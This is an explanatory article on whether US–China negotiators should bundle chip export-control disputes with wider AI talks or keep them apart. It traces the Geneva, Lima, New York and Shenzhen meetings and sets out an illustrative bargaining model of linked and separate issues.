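# Whether to separate security disputes such as chip controls from wider talks on AI

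## What does it mean to bundle or split topics in AI talks?

Since 2023, governments have held a growing number of talks on artificial intelligence, some between two states and some in large forums such as the United Nations. Officials who plan these talks must decide whether to bundle all AI topics, from microchips to the labeling of AI-made images, into one negotiation or split them among several. This choice matters most for the United States and China, whose companies lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and whose governments disagree about chips, the copying of models and regulation.

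After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, speed up work on military crisis communications and continue a Board of Trade on selected economic questions, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Each of these is a track, meaning a line of talks with its own agenda, officials and calendar. None of them resolved the dispute over advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting and an unresolved dispute when the two presidents met again in November.

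### What "AI" covers on a diplomatic agenda

Part of the difficulty is that "AI" can mean many different things. In November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi announced a government channel on AI, but the two sides described it differently. The White House spoke of safety and the risks of advanced systems, while Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned only a dialogue between governments. Graham Webster and Ryan Hass wrote in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (2024) that in many US–China meetings "AI" "does not mean anything specific": it can stand for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, face-swapping apps, ChatGPT or a robot apocalypse. Officials therefore have to choose specific topics before a dialogue can make progress, and without common objectives they risk creating one more place to trade complaints. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence",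 which is no narrower, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The AI topics that governments raise fall into four groups. One is chips and access to models. Chinese officials want to discuss American limits on chip sales, and have brought them up in AI talks since 2024. In September 2026 American officials accused six Chinese companies of copying American products by "distillation", training a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one; the Chinese embassy in Washington has called such allegations "baseless", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Governments can also refuse to use the other side's models. When the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, China's Ministry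 of Commerce protested, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Both governments have been willing to discuss military uses of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope of the agreement is unclear from his wording, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, which is a much smaller set. Security experts in both countries want more, including red lines around nuclear systems and a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI.

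Another group of topics is the shared risks from frontier AI, the harms that could reach both countries whichever of them built the system. American officials pressed for this group first. Lucero, in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (2024), wrote that they saw dialogue as mainly about threats, such as AI-assisted biological warfare or advanced tools in the hands of nonstate groups, while many Chinese experts found these dangers abstract or distant. In September 2026 both governments agreed to the incident channel, which belongs to this group.

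The last group is societal impacts, which covers AI's effects on jobs, privacy, fairness, public information and development. China has pushed the development side, sponsoring a 2024 UN resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity in a "non-discriminatory" environment. Both governments also worry about how to label AI-generated content, and Webster and Hass thought experts from the two countries could usefully make their labeling systems compatible.

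These groups overlap. An AI system that broke into a nuclear command network would be both a military matter and a frontier risk. The word "non-discriminatory" in a resolution about development probably also refers to export controls.

### What the chip controls restrict, and why

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or require a license for it. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has applied them to the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models, and to the equipment for making those chips. In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials decide case by case whether to license exports to China of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The ceiling is a "total processing performance" score of 21,000 and a limit on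 memory bandwidth, above which officials presume refusal. The seller must also show that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. In November 2026 the department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million points of processing performance, or about 570 chips at the January ceiling. The rule also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted to China.

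American officials defend these restrictions as a matter of strategic advantage. They based the January rule on a need to maintain the country's "technological superiority". The November rule, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), aims to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that the best chips are not for sale to "our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chinese officials reject this reasoning and make a security claim of their own. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security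 and suppressing China's high-tech industries. On the same day, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Each government thus thinks that giving way would weaken its military or strategic position. Such hard security disputes are more difficult to settle than ordinary trade complaints because compensation elsewhere may not make up for the loss.

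### Linkage and separation

Issue linkage, or bundling, means making agreement on one topic depend on agreement on another, or negotiating both as one package. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defined it from the standpoint of a single state, which makes its actions on one issue depend on what another state does in a different area. Separation, or splitting, which some writers call compartmentalization, means handling topics so that progress or failure on one does not decide the other. These definitions depend much more on whether one topic is a condition for another than on where or when the topics are discussed. Two delegations can discuss chips and AI accidents on the same day without linking them. Topics assigned to separate committees are still linked if one committee has orders to wait for the other.

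Haas (1980) introduced a further distinction, between tactical and substantive linkage, in *Why Collaborate?*. Tactical linkage ties together topics with no intrinsic connection in order to gain leverage. For example, a government might refuse to discuss AI accidents until the other side bought more of its soybeans. In substantive linkage, the topics are so closely related that negotiators cannot settle one well without the other. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Governments that want to limit such models then need to know where the chips are, so their safety talks will involve chip policy even if nobody is seeking leverage.

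Which links count as substantive can change. Haas attributed much of this to knowledge, since governments change what they treat as one issue as they learn more and revise their aims. He also thought that negotiators could package topics prematurely. His example was the Law of the Sea talks, which covered ocean resources that in his view had little in common beyond lying "on or under the water". The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this passage and calls it flatly wrong, but his concern applies fairly well to AI. Labeling synthetic video and automating nuclear command are both called AI and involve some of the same mathematics, but it is not obvious that they have much else in common.

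The parties are not neutral judges of whether a link is real. When American officials tried to keep AI risks apart from export controls at the 2024 Geneva meeting, their Chinese counterparts resisted. According to Project Syndicate, they did so because many Chinese experts saw the American approach as a ploy to keep China in second place, since the risks lay in the future while the controls were already hurting Chinese industry. An American negotiator could reply that China was using a safety dialogue to press a trade grievance, so the two sides were arguing partly about whether the link was tactical or substantive.

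### How negotiators separate topics, and how they bundle them

The simplest way to separate a topic is to leave it off the agenda. Webster and Hass recommended this for one grievance from each side. They argued that trying to settle export controls in the AI channel would be a "nonstarter" because the Biden administration held so firmly to its chip policy, and that an American attempt to condemn Chinese domestic surveillance there would also fail. But they kept data sharing, content labels and military uses on the agenda, and hoped for an early understanding that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. They chose topics by the chance of agreement and did not exclude one merely because it touched on security. American chip policy now seems less fixed than it did in 2024, which weakens one premise of their advice. Officials loosened the rules in January 2026 and tightened them in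 November. UN members drew a different line by limiting the General Assembly's AI dialogue to non-military uses. Negotiators can also bundle topics by putting the disputed one on the same agenda as the rest. The Straits Times's list of expected talking points for the September 2026 summit, for example, included military risks, model copying, chip exports and regulation.

Negotiators can also move a topic to another forum, as the tracks agreed in September 2026 do for incidents, military communications and trade. They can go further and leave a topic to unofficial talks, known as Track II, between experts who do not speak for their governments. Lucero wanted much of the detailed work done in such talks, and favored several narrow bargains over a single AI treaty.

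Bundling by forum means sending the same people to handle every topic. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York that September to prepare possible agreements on trade, AI and critical minerals, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) noted that the AI dialogue took place during the economic and trade consultations. Even if the forums are separate, the same people may work on both sets of topics. Commerce issued the November chip rule, but Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

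Negotiators can also split off a topic by postponing it. At Shenzhen the two presidents discussed trade but left planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country, and the fate of their tariff truce, for a later meeting, probably the G20 summit in Miami in December. Conversely, negotiators can bundle topics by refusing to finalize any part before the rest. The strictest version is the single undertaking, the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed and that all members accept the whole package. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, modeled a more general requirement they call "tie-in", under which agreements must span several policy areas so that countries cannot sign up for one alone.

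Finally, the two sides can act in parallel without a bargain. A Chinese regulator has released a body of Chinese text for training language models, and American companies have released open models that anyone may use. Developers in poorer countries can gain from both, though neither government promised the other anything. Bundling would instead mean an explicit exchange, such as licenses for a certain class of chip in return for inspections of the data centers that receive the chips. Each side could then withhold its part if the other defaulted, but the link would also add a way for the deal to fail.

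One week in November 2026 shows why people disagree about whether to separate security disputes from wider AI talks. On Monday the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules, on Tuesday two Chinese ministries objected, and on Thursday Trump and Xi met and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human control of military AI. Bessent said that the accord had "nothing to do with competition". Someone who favors separation can point out that a hard security dispute got worse without preventing an agreement on something else. A skeptic can answer that the agreement may have required little of either side, that the chip dispute was left for the next meeting, and that whichever government wanted the accord more got it without giving anything in return. They disagree about when separation protects cooperation and when it only postpones the dispute or gives away leverage.

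## What happened when the United States and China put AI on the agenda?

In 2023, as in November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on something about AI within weeks of new American chip controls. The Commerce Department tightened its rules that October, and four weeks later Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI. They also restored contacts between their militaries and promised to work together against the fentanyl trade, so AI was one of several modest improvements. Xi complained at the meeting about American export controls, but neither government announced any condition tying the AI talks to the controls.

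### One round in Geneva

The talks took place six months later, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. The American leaders specialized in technology, while Yang specialized in the United States. Yang brought officials from technical ministries, but the difference in leadership probably still affected what each side wanted from the talks. An official responsible for relations with Washington has grievances to deliver, and chips were near the top of the list. The American choice was also awkward, since Chhabra had helped design the chip controls that his government wanted to keep out of the talks.

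Each side used the closed meeting about shared risks to complain about the other. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, reported both governments' summaries. Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, said that the two sides had compared their approaches to "AI safety and risk management" and that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. She did not say which misuse she meant. In the Chinese summary, Yang's department acknowledged that AI poses risks but took "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". That phrase is general, but it probably covered the chip controls and Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI.

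Some later accounts describe the Geneva meeting as mainly about military uses of AI, and others, including Lucero's in Project Syndicate, as an American attempt to discuss extreme risks. The official summaries support neither version well, because neither government mentioned weapons, nuclear command or biological threats. Watson called for systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy", the language of an American-sponsored UN resolution from two months earlier that covers only non-military AI. The delegates may have discussed military questions and agreed not to say so, but the published record fits a general exchange about AI risk in which the Chinese side brought up export controls against American wishes.

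No second round followed under Biden, and it is hard to say how much the dispute over chips contributed. The Chinese delegation had made clear that the dialogue left out its main grievance, the chip controls. But the first round also took place six months before an American election, and neither government had much reason to put effort into talks that the next president might end.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

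Presidents Biden and Xi took the next step in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which was much more specific than anything from Geneva. It was new for China, although the United States, Britain and France had made similar pledges in 2022. The presidents also called for care in developing military AI.

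It also required little change from either country because, as far as outsiders know, neither had plans to let a machine decide on a launch. The presidents did not mention early warning or targeting, where AI could influence a human decision without replacing it, and they provided no way to check compliance.

Sixteen days later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and added 140 entities to its list of foreign buyers for which exporters need a license. The next day, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement. But the presidents had not set up a committee, a calendar or further work in Lima, so neither government had anything to suspend in protest.

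### AI moves into the trade talks

AI returned to the agenda in 2026, after a tariff war and a truce in 2025 that covered rare earths and some export controls. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the results as gains for American workers, farmers and industry, and announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" with China. The presidents also discussed AI regulation and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

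Analysts disagreed somewhat about how much this was worth. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) said the summit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. Specialists in DigiChina's Stanford-based forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were less sure what the newly announced channels would deliver.

The AI agenda item did not include chips, but China may have had chip controls in mind. Analysts at CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing hoped to forestall new tariffs and export controls. If they are right, avoiding more chip controls was one of China's reasons for wanting the friendlier relationship in which the AI talks began. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, also attended the summit.

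By July the two sides had a rough agenda for the autumn. Asia Times (2026) expected the main subjects to be the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. The second would let American officials raise their complaint about copied models. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing its lead, and predicted that it would further tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did four months later.

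The talks took place in New York on Sunday, September 20, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) named Bessent, He Lifeng and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, all economic officials. The leaders of the US delegation in Geneva had come from the National Security Council and the State Department. Bessent told reporters that the talks had focused on trade and AI and that the two sides would meet again, but gave no further details.

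China's Ministry of Commerce placed AI more explicitly within the trade talks. Its spokesperson, He Yadong, called the New York meeting the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the round also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the 2025 truce. Follow-up would go through the same mechanism. He did not name export controls on chips, but the truce covers some export controls, and a trade negotiator can raise the subject at any time. In a July video call, Global Times also reported, He Lifeng had complained to Bessent about recent American trade curbs.

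Neither government seems to have explained why it gave AI to its trade negotiators, but convenience is a likely reason. Bessent and He Lifeng already met regularly and had direct access to their presidents, whereas the Geneva channel had lapsed after one meeting. The drawback of using the trade consultations was that a tariff dispute could disrupt the talks on AI.

### Two texts from Washington

Xi met Trump at the White House on September 24. Trump had written beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted new curbs. Given that disagreement, they could probably agree to little more than to keep talking and to warn each other of accidents.

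*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report on the results, quotes both governments' texts, and they match almost clause for clause. Each government announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. This was an improvement on 2023, when the two sides' descriptions of their agreement did not match. The remaining differences are small:

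| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they counted New York as the start of the dialogue. The American deadline was looser because it allowed a meeting in October.

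An American announcement that China has accepted a point is not enough to establish that it has. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). But the State Council still wrote "AI", as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Either Xi did not agree, or he agreed to something that his officials saw no need to apply.

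The names could also affect how the incident channel works. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and a present-day model that shut down a bank's network would not qualify. The Trump administration uses the word for all AI, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. But as Berkowitz pointed out, they have not said publicly which incidents call for a warning or what a warning should contain. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), they also have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argued in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their concern is sensible, because governments have sometimes left hotlines unanswered.

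The governments dealt with military matters separately, agreeing to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report's long list of other results includes a two-month extension of the trade truce, Chinese purchases of American coal, work on rare earth supplies and Chinese controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl, but not advanced chips. The Al Jazeera report noted that the governments would keep discussing "technology transfer licensing", which may cover the chip dispute. If so, the governments had separated AI safety from chips on the agenda, but trade officials were still involved with both. Greer, who negotiates tariffs, told Al Jazeera that setting up communication on AI was one of the main challenges.

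### The November chip rules and the Shenzhen meeting

Before the next summit, officials on each side described larger plans for the dialogue. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, told American visitors on October 23 that the two countries should guard against risks and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent described a narrower plan in a speech on November 10, saying he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Treasury is not an obvious place to find people with the technical skills for this work.

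Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department issued the rule on rented computing power, which Bessent's Treasury had helped to write. The rule also tightened the controls on chipmaking. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, factories that make advanced chips for designers without American approval must presume that those chips fall under the export controls, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. The firm says the rule took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay for the data-center requirement. If so, Chinese companies had not yet lost any rented computing power under the rule when the presidents met.

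Domestic politics can explain the timing. Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections, and Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight. Huang had resigned from Nvidia four days earlier, after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying allegations a smear. There is no public sign that American officials meant the rule as leverage in the AI talks. In Beijing, the Commerce Ministry had announced the AI dialogue in September and also threatened countermeasures against the rule.

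The presidents met for about an hour on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to communicate more closely on AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua attributed no remark about AI to Trump, and mentioned neither military decisions nor chips. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favored "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

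These accounts overlap on human control of AI and on little else. As Xinhua reported it, Xi's sentence is a proposal about all AI, whereas Bessent described an agreement about military AI. Xi may have agreed, and Chinese officials may have preferred a vaguer public line, but after the disagreement over "super intelligence", Bessent's word is not enough to settle it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. On this evidence, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement but less firm, because in 2024 both governments published the same commitment.

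It is unclear whether the presidents discussed the new chip rule. Bessent discussed it afterwards and defended the chip controls in the same television interview in which he announced the military understanding on AI with China. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s they could buy under license because they wanted to build their own chips. He also played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how strict chip restrictions should be, according to AsiaOne.

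The two governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue for November, and it is unclear whether they held one. EconoTimes still described the round as due on November 17. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and officials may count the presidents' conversation, or a talk between aides alongside it, as the promised round. But neither government seems to have announced a separate session, its participants or its results.

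The next meeting is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda covers trade matters left over from Shenzhen, including the tariff cuts and the truce. According to Ng, the truce expires on January 10, 2027. The Board of Trade first met only on November 13, by video. Neither government has publicly listed chips or the incident channel among the matters to decide in Miami.

### Why the November rules were a weak test

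China did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting over the chip rules, and Xi asked for closer communication on AI three days after the rules came out. This is evidence that new chip controls don't always end talks on AI risk, but much weaker evidence that the two subjects are now separate.

China did not react strongly partly because Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that week. Ng noted that Xi wanted to show that Beijing could keep up its engagement with Washington, and a quarrel with Trump would have spoiled the occasion, whatever its effect on AI. The rules were also not much of a surprise, since Chinese commentators had predicted in July that controls would tighten. China could still carry out its threat of countermeasures after the summit.

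The AI agreement was also easy to reach, because Xi had already asked for human control of AI in September and accepted it for nuclear launches in 2024. Any damage from the chip rules would probably show up in harder work, such as sharing test methods or deciding which accidents to report. It is not publicly known whether officials have begun any of that work.

Bundling could also have produced the same result. China was waiting for tariff cuts and an extension of the truce, which gave it a reason to put up with a chip rule. The AI talks may have survived because they were part of a larger bargain that both sides wanted to keep. The fact that the meeting went ahead does not show whether bundling or separation was responsible. Distinguishing between them would require a case in which the trade talks failed and the AI talks continued, or in which Washington tightened the chip controls when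 China had no trade deal to protect.

The earlier episodes offer limited evidence. In 2023, 2024 and 2026 the presidents made statements about AI within about a month of new chip controls, so statements at that level appear fairly robust to chip disputes. Some of this timing is coincidence, because Washington revises its chip rules often. Regular talks between officials have a poorer record. The Geneva dialogue stopped after one round, and the dialogue that began in New York has not, as far as is publicly known, met again. This may be because a joint statement requires only brief goodwill, while a working dialogue requires officials to keep meeting when relations are bad.

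Sharing officials with the trade talks could help or hurt the AI dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng know what each side stands to lose from a rupture, and they can try to contain a quarrel over chips before it reaches the dialogue. But the dialogue's only confirmed session, in New York, took place within a round of trade consultations. If Trump and Xi let the truce lapse in January and the consultations stop, the dialogue will face a harder test than the November chip rules, because it will have no meeting of its own unless the two governments create one.

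## When does combining issues make a deal, and when does it destroy one?

The Shenzhen meeting could not show whether bundling or separation kept the AI talks going in November 2026. Bargaining theory gives conditions under which each approach should work. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, started from the point that negotiators choose which issues to bargain over, and that this choice can determine whether any deal is possible. He described the effects using the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal.

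Adding an issue can make a deal possible where none was before. Economists who study trade talks have worked out an example with a large country and a small neighbor whose pollution drifts across the border. Cleaning up the pollution would make the large country 10% better off and the small one 7.5% worse off, so the small country refuses. Cutting tariffs would make the small country about 21% better off and the large one slightly worse off, so the large country refuses. If they did both, the large country would gain about 9% and the small one about 14%.

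Adding an issue can also benefit one side at the other's expense. A government that could easily do without a tariff truce might refuse to renew it unless the other government handed over the results of its AI safety tests. The other government may agree, yet end up worse off than if the issues had been kept separate. In other cases, an added issue prevents a deal altogether. Two governments that would both sign an agreement to report AI accidents may be unable to agree if it must also settle chip sales. Sebenius also cautioned that changing the agenda can bring unforeseen complexity and connections, which is a practical objection even when a package appears to offer greater gains.

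### A worked example

A simple model from trade economics shows roughly where the line falls. Two countries bargain over two issues, and each cares more about a different one. Suppose that country 1 cares most about exchanging safety information on AI and country 2 cares most about access to chips. Their gains, compared with having no deal, are:

U1 = 3x + (1 − c − y)

U2 = (0.8 − x) + 3y

Here x is country 1's share of the gains from the safety exchange and y is country 2's share of the gains from chip access, both between 0 and 1. Country 1 values a unit of the safety gains three times as much as country 2 does, and country 2 values a unit of the chip gains three times as much as country 1 does. The 0.8 is 1 minus the 0.2 that country 2 loses by opening up its safety work. The term c is what country 1 loses by granting chip access, such as military advantage. The numbers are illustrative,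 not estimates for the United States or China.

In the model, the two countries take turns making offers, and each loses a little from every delay. When the delays are very short, the countries end up close to the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution.

In the first case, the cost of chip access is low (c = 0.2) and the two countries negotiate safety and chips separately. In the safety talks, the product of their gains is 3x × (0.8 − x), which is largest at x = 0.4, where country 1 gains 1.2 and country 2 gains 0.4. In the chip talks, the product is (0.8 − y) × 3y, which is largest at y = 0.4, where country 1 gains 0.4 and country 2 gains 1.2. Each country gains 1.6 in total.

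In a package, each country can give up the issue it cares less about. Country 1 takes all the safety gains and country 2 takes all the chip gains, so x and y both equal 1. Country 1 then gets 3 + 0.8 − 1 = 2.8, and country 2 gets −0.2 + 3 = 2.8. If either country gave back part of its favored issue, it would lose three units for every unit that the other gained. Each country loses 0.2 on the issue it conceded, so it would have rejected those terms in separate talks on that issue.

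If chip access harms country 1 more, with c = 1.5, country 1 would lose from any deal on chips alone. Separate talks would then produce only the safety agreement, worth 1.2 to country 1 and 0.4 to country 2. A package still gives country 1 a gain of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and country 2 gets 2.8 as before. Country 1 does better by including an issue on which it can only lose, because country 2 makes safety concessions in return. This remains true until c reaches 1.8, where country 1 gets 1.2 either way.

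At c = 3.5, country 1 does worse under the package than in separate talks, which still give the two countries 1.2 and 0.4. In a package, country 1 needs all the safety gains to make up for its loss on chips, so x = 1. Country 1 then gets 0.5 − y and country 2 gets 3y − 0.2. The product of these is largest when y is about 0.28, which gives them about 0.22 and 0.65. Country 2 prefers the package, but country 1 refuses to link the issues because it would lose most of what it gains from separate talks.

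At c = 4, the package has no zone of possible agreement. Even if country 1 took all the safety gains and conceded none of the chip gains, it would only break even, and country 2 would lose 0.2. If the two governments have committed to settling both issues or neither, they get no deal and lose the safety agreement they could have had separately.

| Cost of chip access to country 1 (c) | Gains from separate talks (country 1, country 2) | Gains from a package (country 1, country 2) |
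|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6, 1.6 | 2.8, 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.2, 0.4 | 1.5, 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 1.2, 0.4 | 0.22, 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.2, 0.4 | No deal |

Much of the disagreement about bundling chips with AI safety is therefore about c. Someone who thinks that a licensed Nvidia H200 adds little to Chinese military power will place c near the top of the table. Moolenaar, the committee chairman who opposes selling China the best chips, would presumably place it at the bottom. The model cannot be used to decide who is right. But it does show that a country can lose on chips and still gain from the package, so a loss on chips is sufficient reason to keep them out of the talks only if it is large compared with what the other side can offer in return.

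The value of c also depends on how negotiators define the issue. They can sometimes make a deal by splitting one issue into parts, which is different from keeping two issues apart. *Cogito, Ergo Contraho* gives the example of the Sinai. As long as Egypt and Israel argued about how much land each would get, neither could gain any without the other losing it. But Egypt wanted sovereignty and Israel wanted security, so Egypt got the land back on the condition that it be demilitarized. Chip access also has several parts. The seller's government gives up less by allowing the sale of last year's chips to a company that makes translation software than by allowing the sale of the newest ones to anybody who asks. Negotiators who treat these as one issue may find c too high for any deal.

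### Refusing to link as a commitment

At c = 3.5, refusing to combine the issues protects country 1 because in separate talks it can put off a chip deal forever without losing anything on safety. In a package, every week spent arguing about chips also delays the safety exchange, which country 1 wants most. Country 2 can use country 1's impatience for that exchange to get some chip access. Keeping chips out of the talks commits country 1 to not giving way, so country 2 gains nothing by waiting.

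The commitment works only if the other side believes it. The United States rewrote its chip rules twice in 2026, so it will have some trouble convincing anyone that the subject is closed. Country 2 could also respond by refusing safety talks until chips are on the agenda. At c = 3.5, it would lose the 0.4 it gets from the safety agreement, while country 1 would lose 1.2. Country 2 may think the threat is worth making because country 1 would lose three times as much.

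The model takes as given whether the countries link the issues, so it leaves out this quarrel over the agenda. In practice, countries bargain over whether to link them too, as American and Chinese officials did in Geneva. Refusing to link can also be a mistake. If country 1 has announced that chips are never negotiable and c is really 1.5, it loses 0.3 by refusing, and country 2 loses much more.

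### Talks in turn and talks side by side

"Separate talks" can mean talks held at the same time or one after the other, and the results differ. If neither issue imposes a loss on anyone, so that the 0.8 becomes 1 and c is 0, separate talks held at the same time give each country 2, and a package gives each country 3. If the countries settle safety first, put that agreement into effect and only then discuss chips, country 1 gets 3.5 and country 2 gets 1.5. Starting with chips reverses the two numbers.

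A country benefits from negotiating its favorite issue first because of how delay affects each stage of the talks. While the countries discuss safety, delay also holds up the chip talks, which country 2 is anxious to reach, so country 2 gives way. Once the safety agreement is in force, country 1 has what it most wanted and can take its time haggling over chips. It ends up with all the safety gains and half of the chip gains. Country 2 does worse than it would have in two unconnected talks.

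This gives Chinese officials a reason to resist a safety-first agenda even if they take AI risks seriously. If they accepted an American offer to deal with safety now and chips later, they would give up their leverage before negotiating the subject they care about. The offer is even less attractive if c is 1 or more, because country 1 will then refuse any deal on chips alone, making a promise to discuss them later worthless. One remedy is to negotiate the issues in turn but put nothing into effect until both are settled, which usually leads to the same result as a package. Trade negotiators formalized this in the single undertaking.

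Some practitioners recommend starting with easy issues, because quick agreements build trust and momentum. Others would start with hard ones, to show toughness or to avoid wasting time if the hard issues prove impossible. Busch and Horstmann (1999) model this choice in *The Game of Negotiations*, where a buyer and a seller bargain over two goods. Both know what the buyer would pay for one of them, which makes it the easy issue. Only the buyer knows whether the other good is worth a lot or a little to him, so agreement on it may take longer. Either party can make an offer on one good or on both together.

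Researchers found that the order in which parties settle issues depends on when agreements take effect. If each agreement takes effect as soon as the parties reach it, they settle the easy issue first. If nothing takes effect until they have settled everything, the order may not matter, but when it does, they settle the larger issue first. All parties prefer agreements that take effect one at a time.

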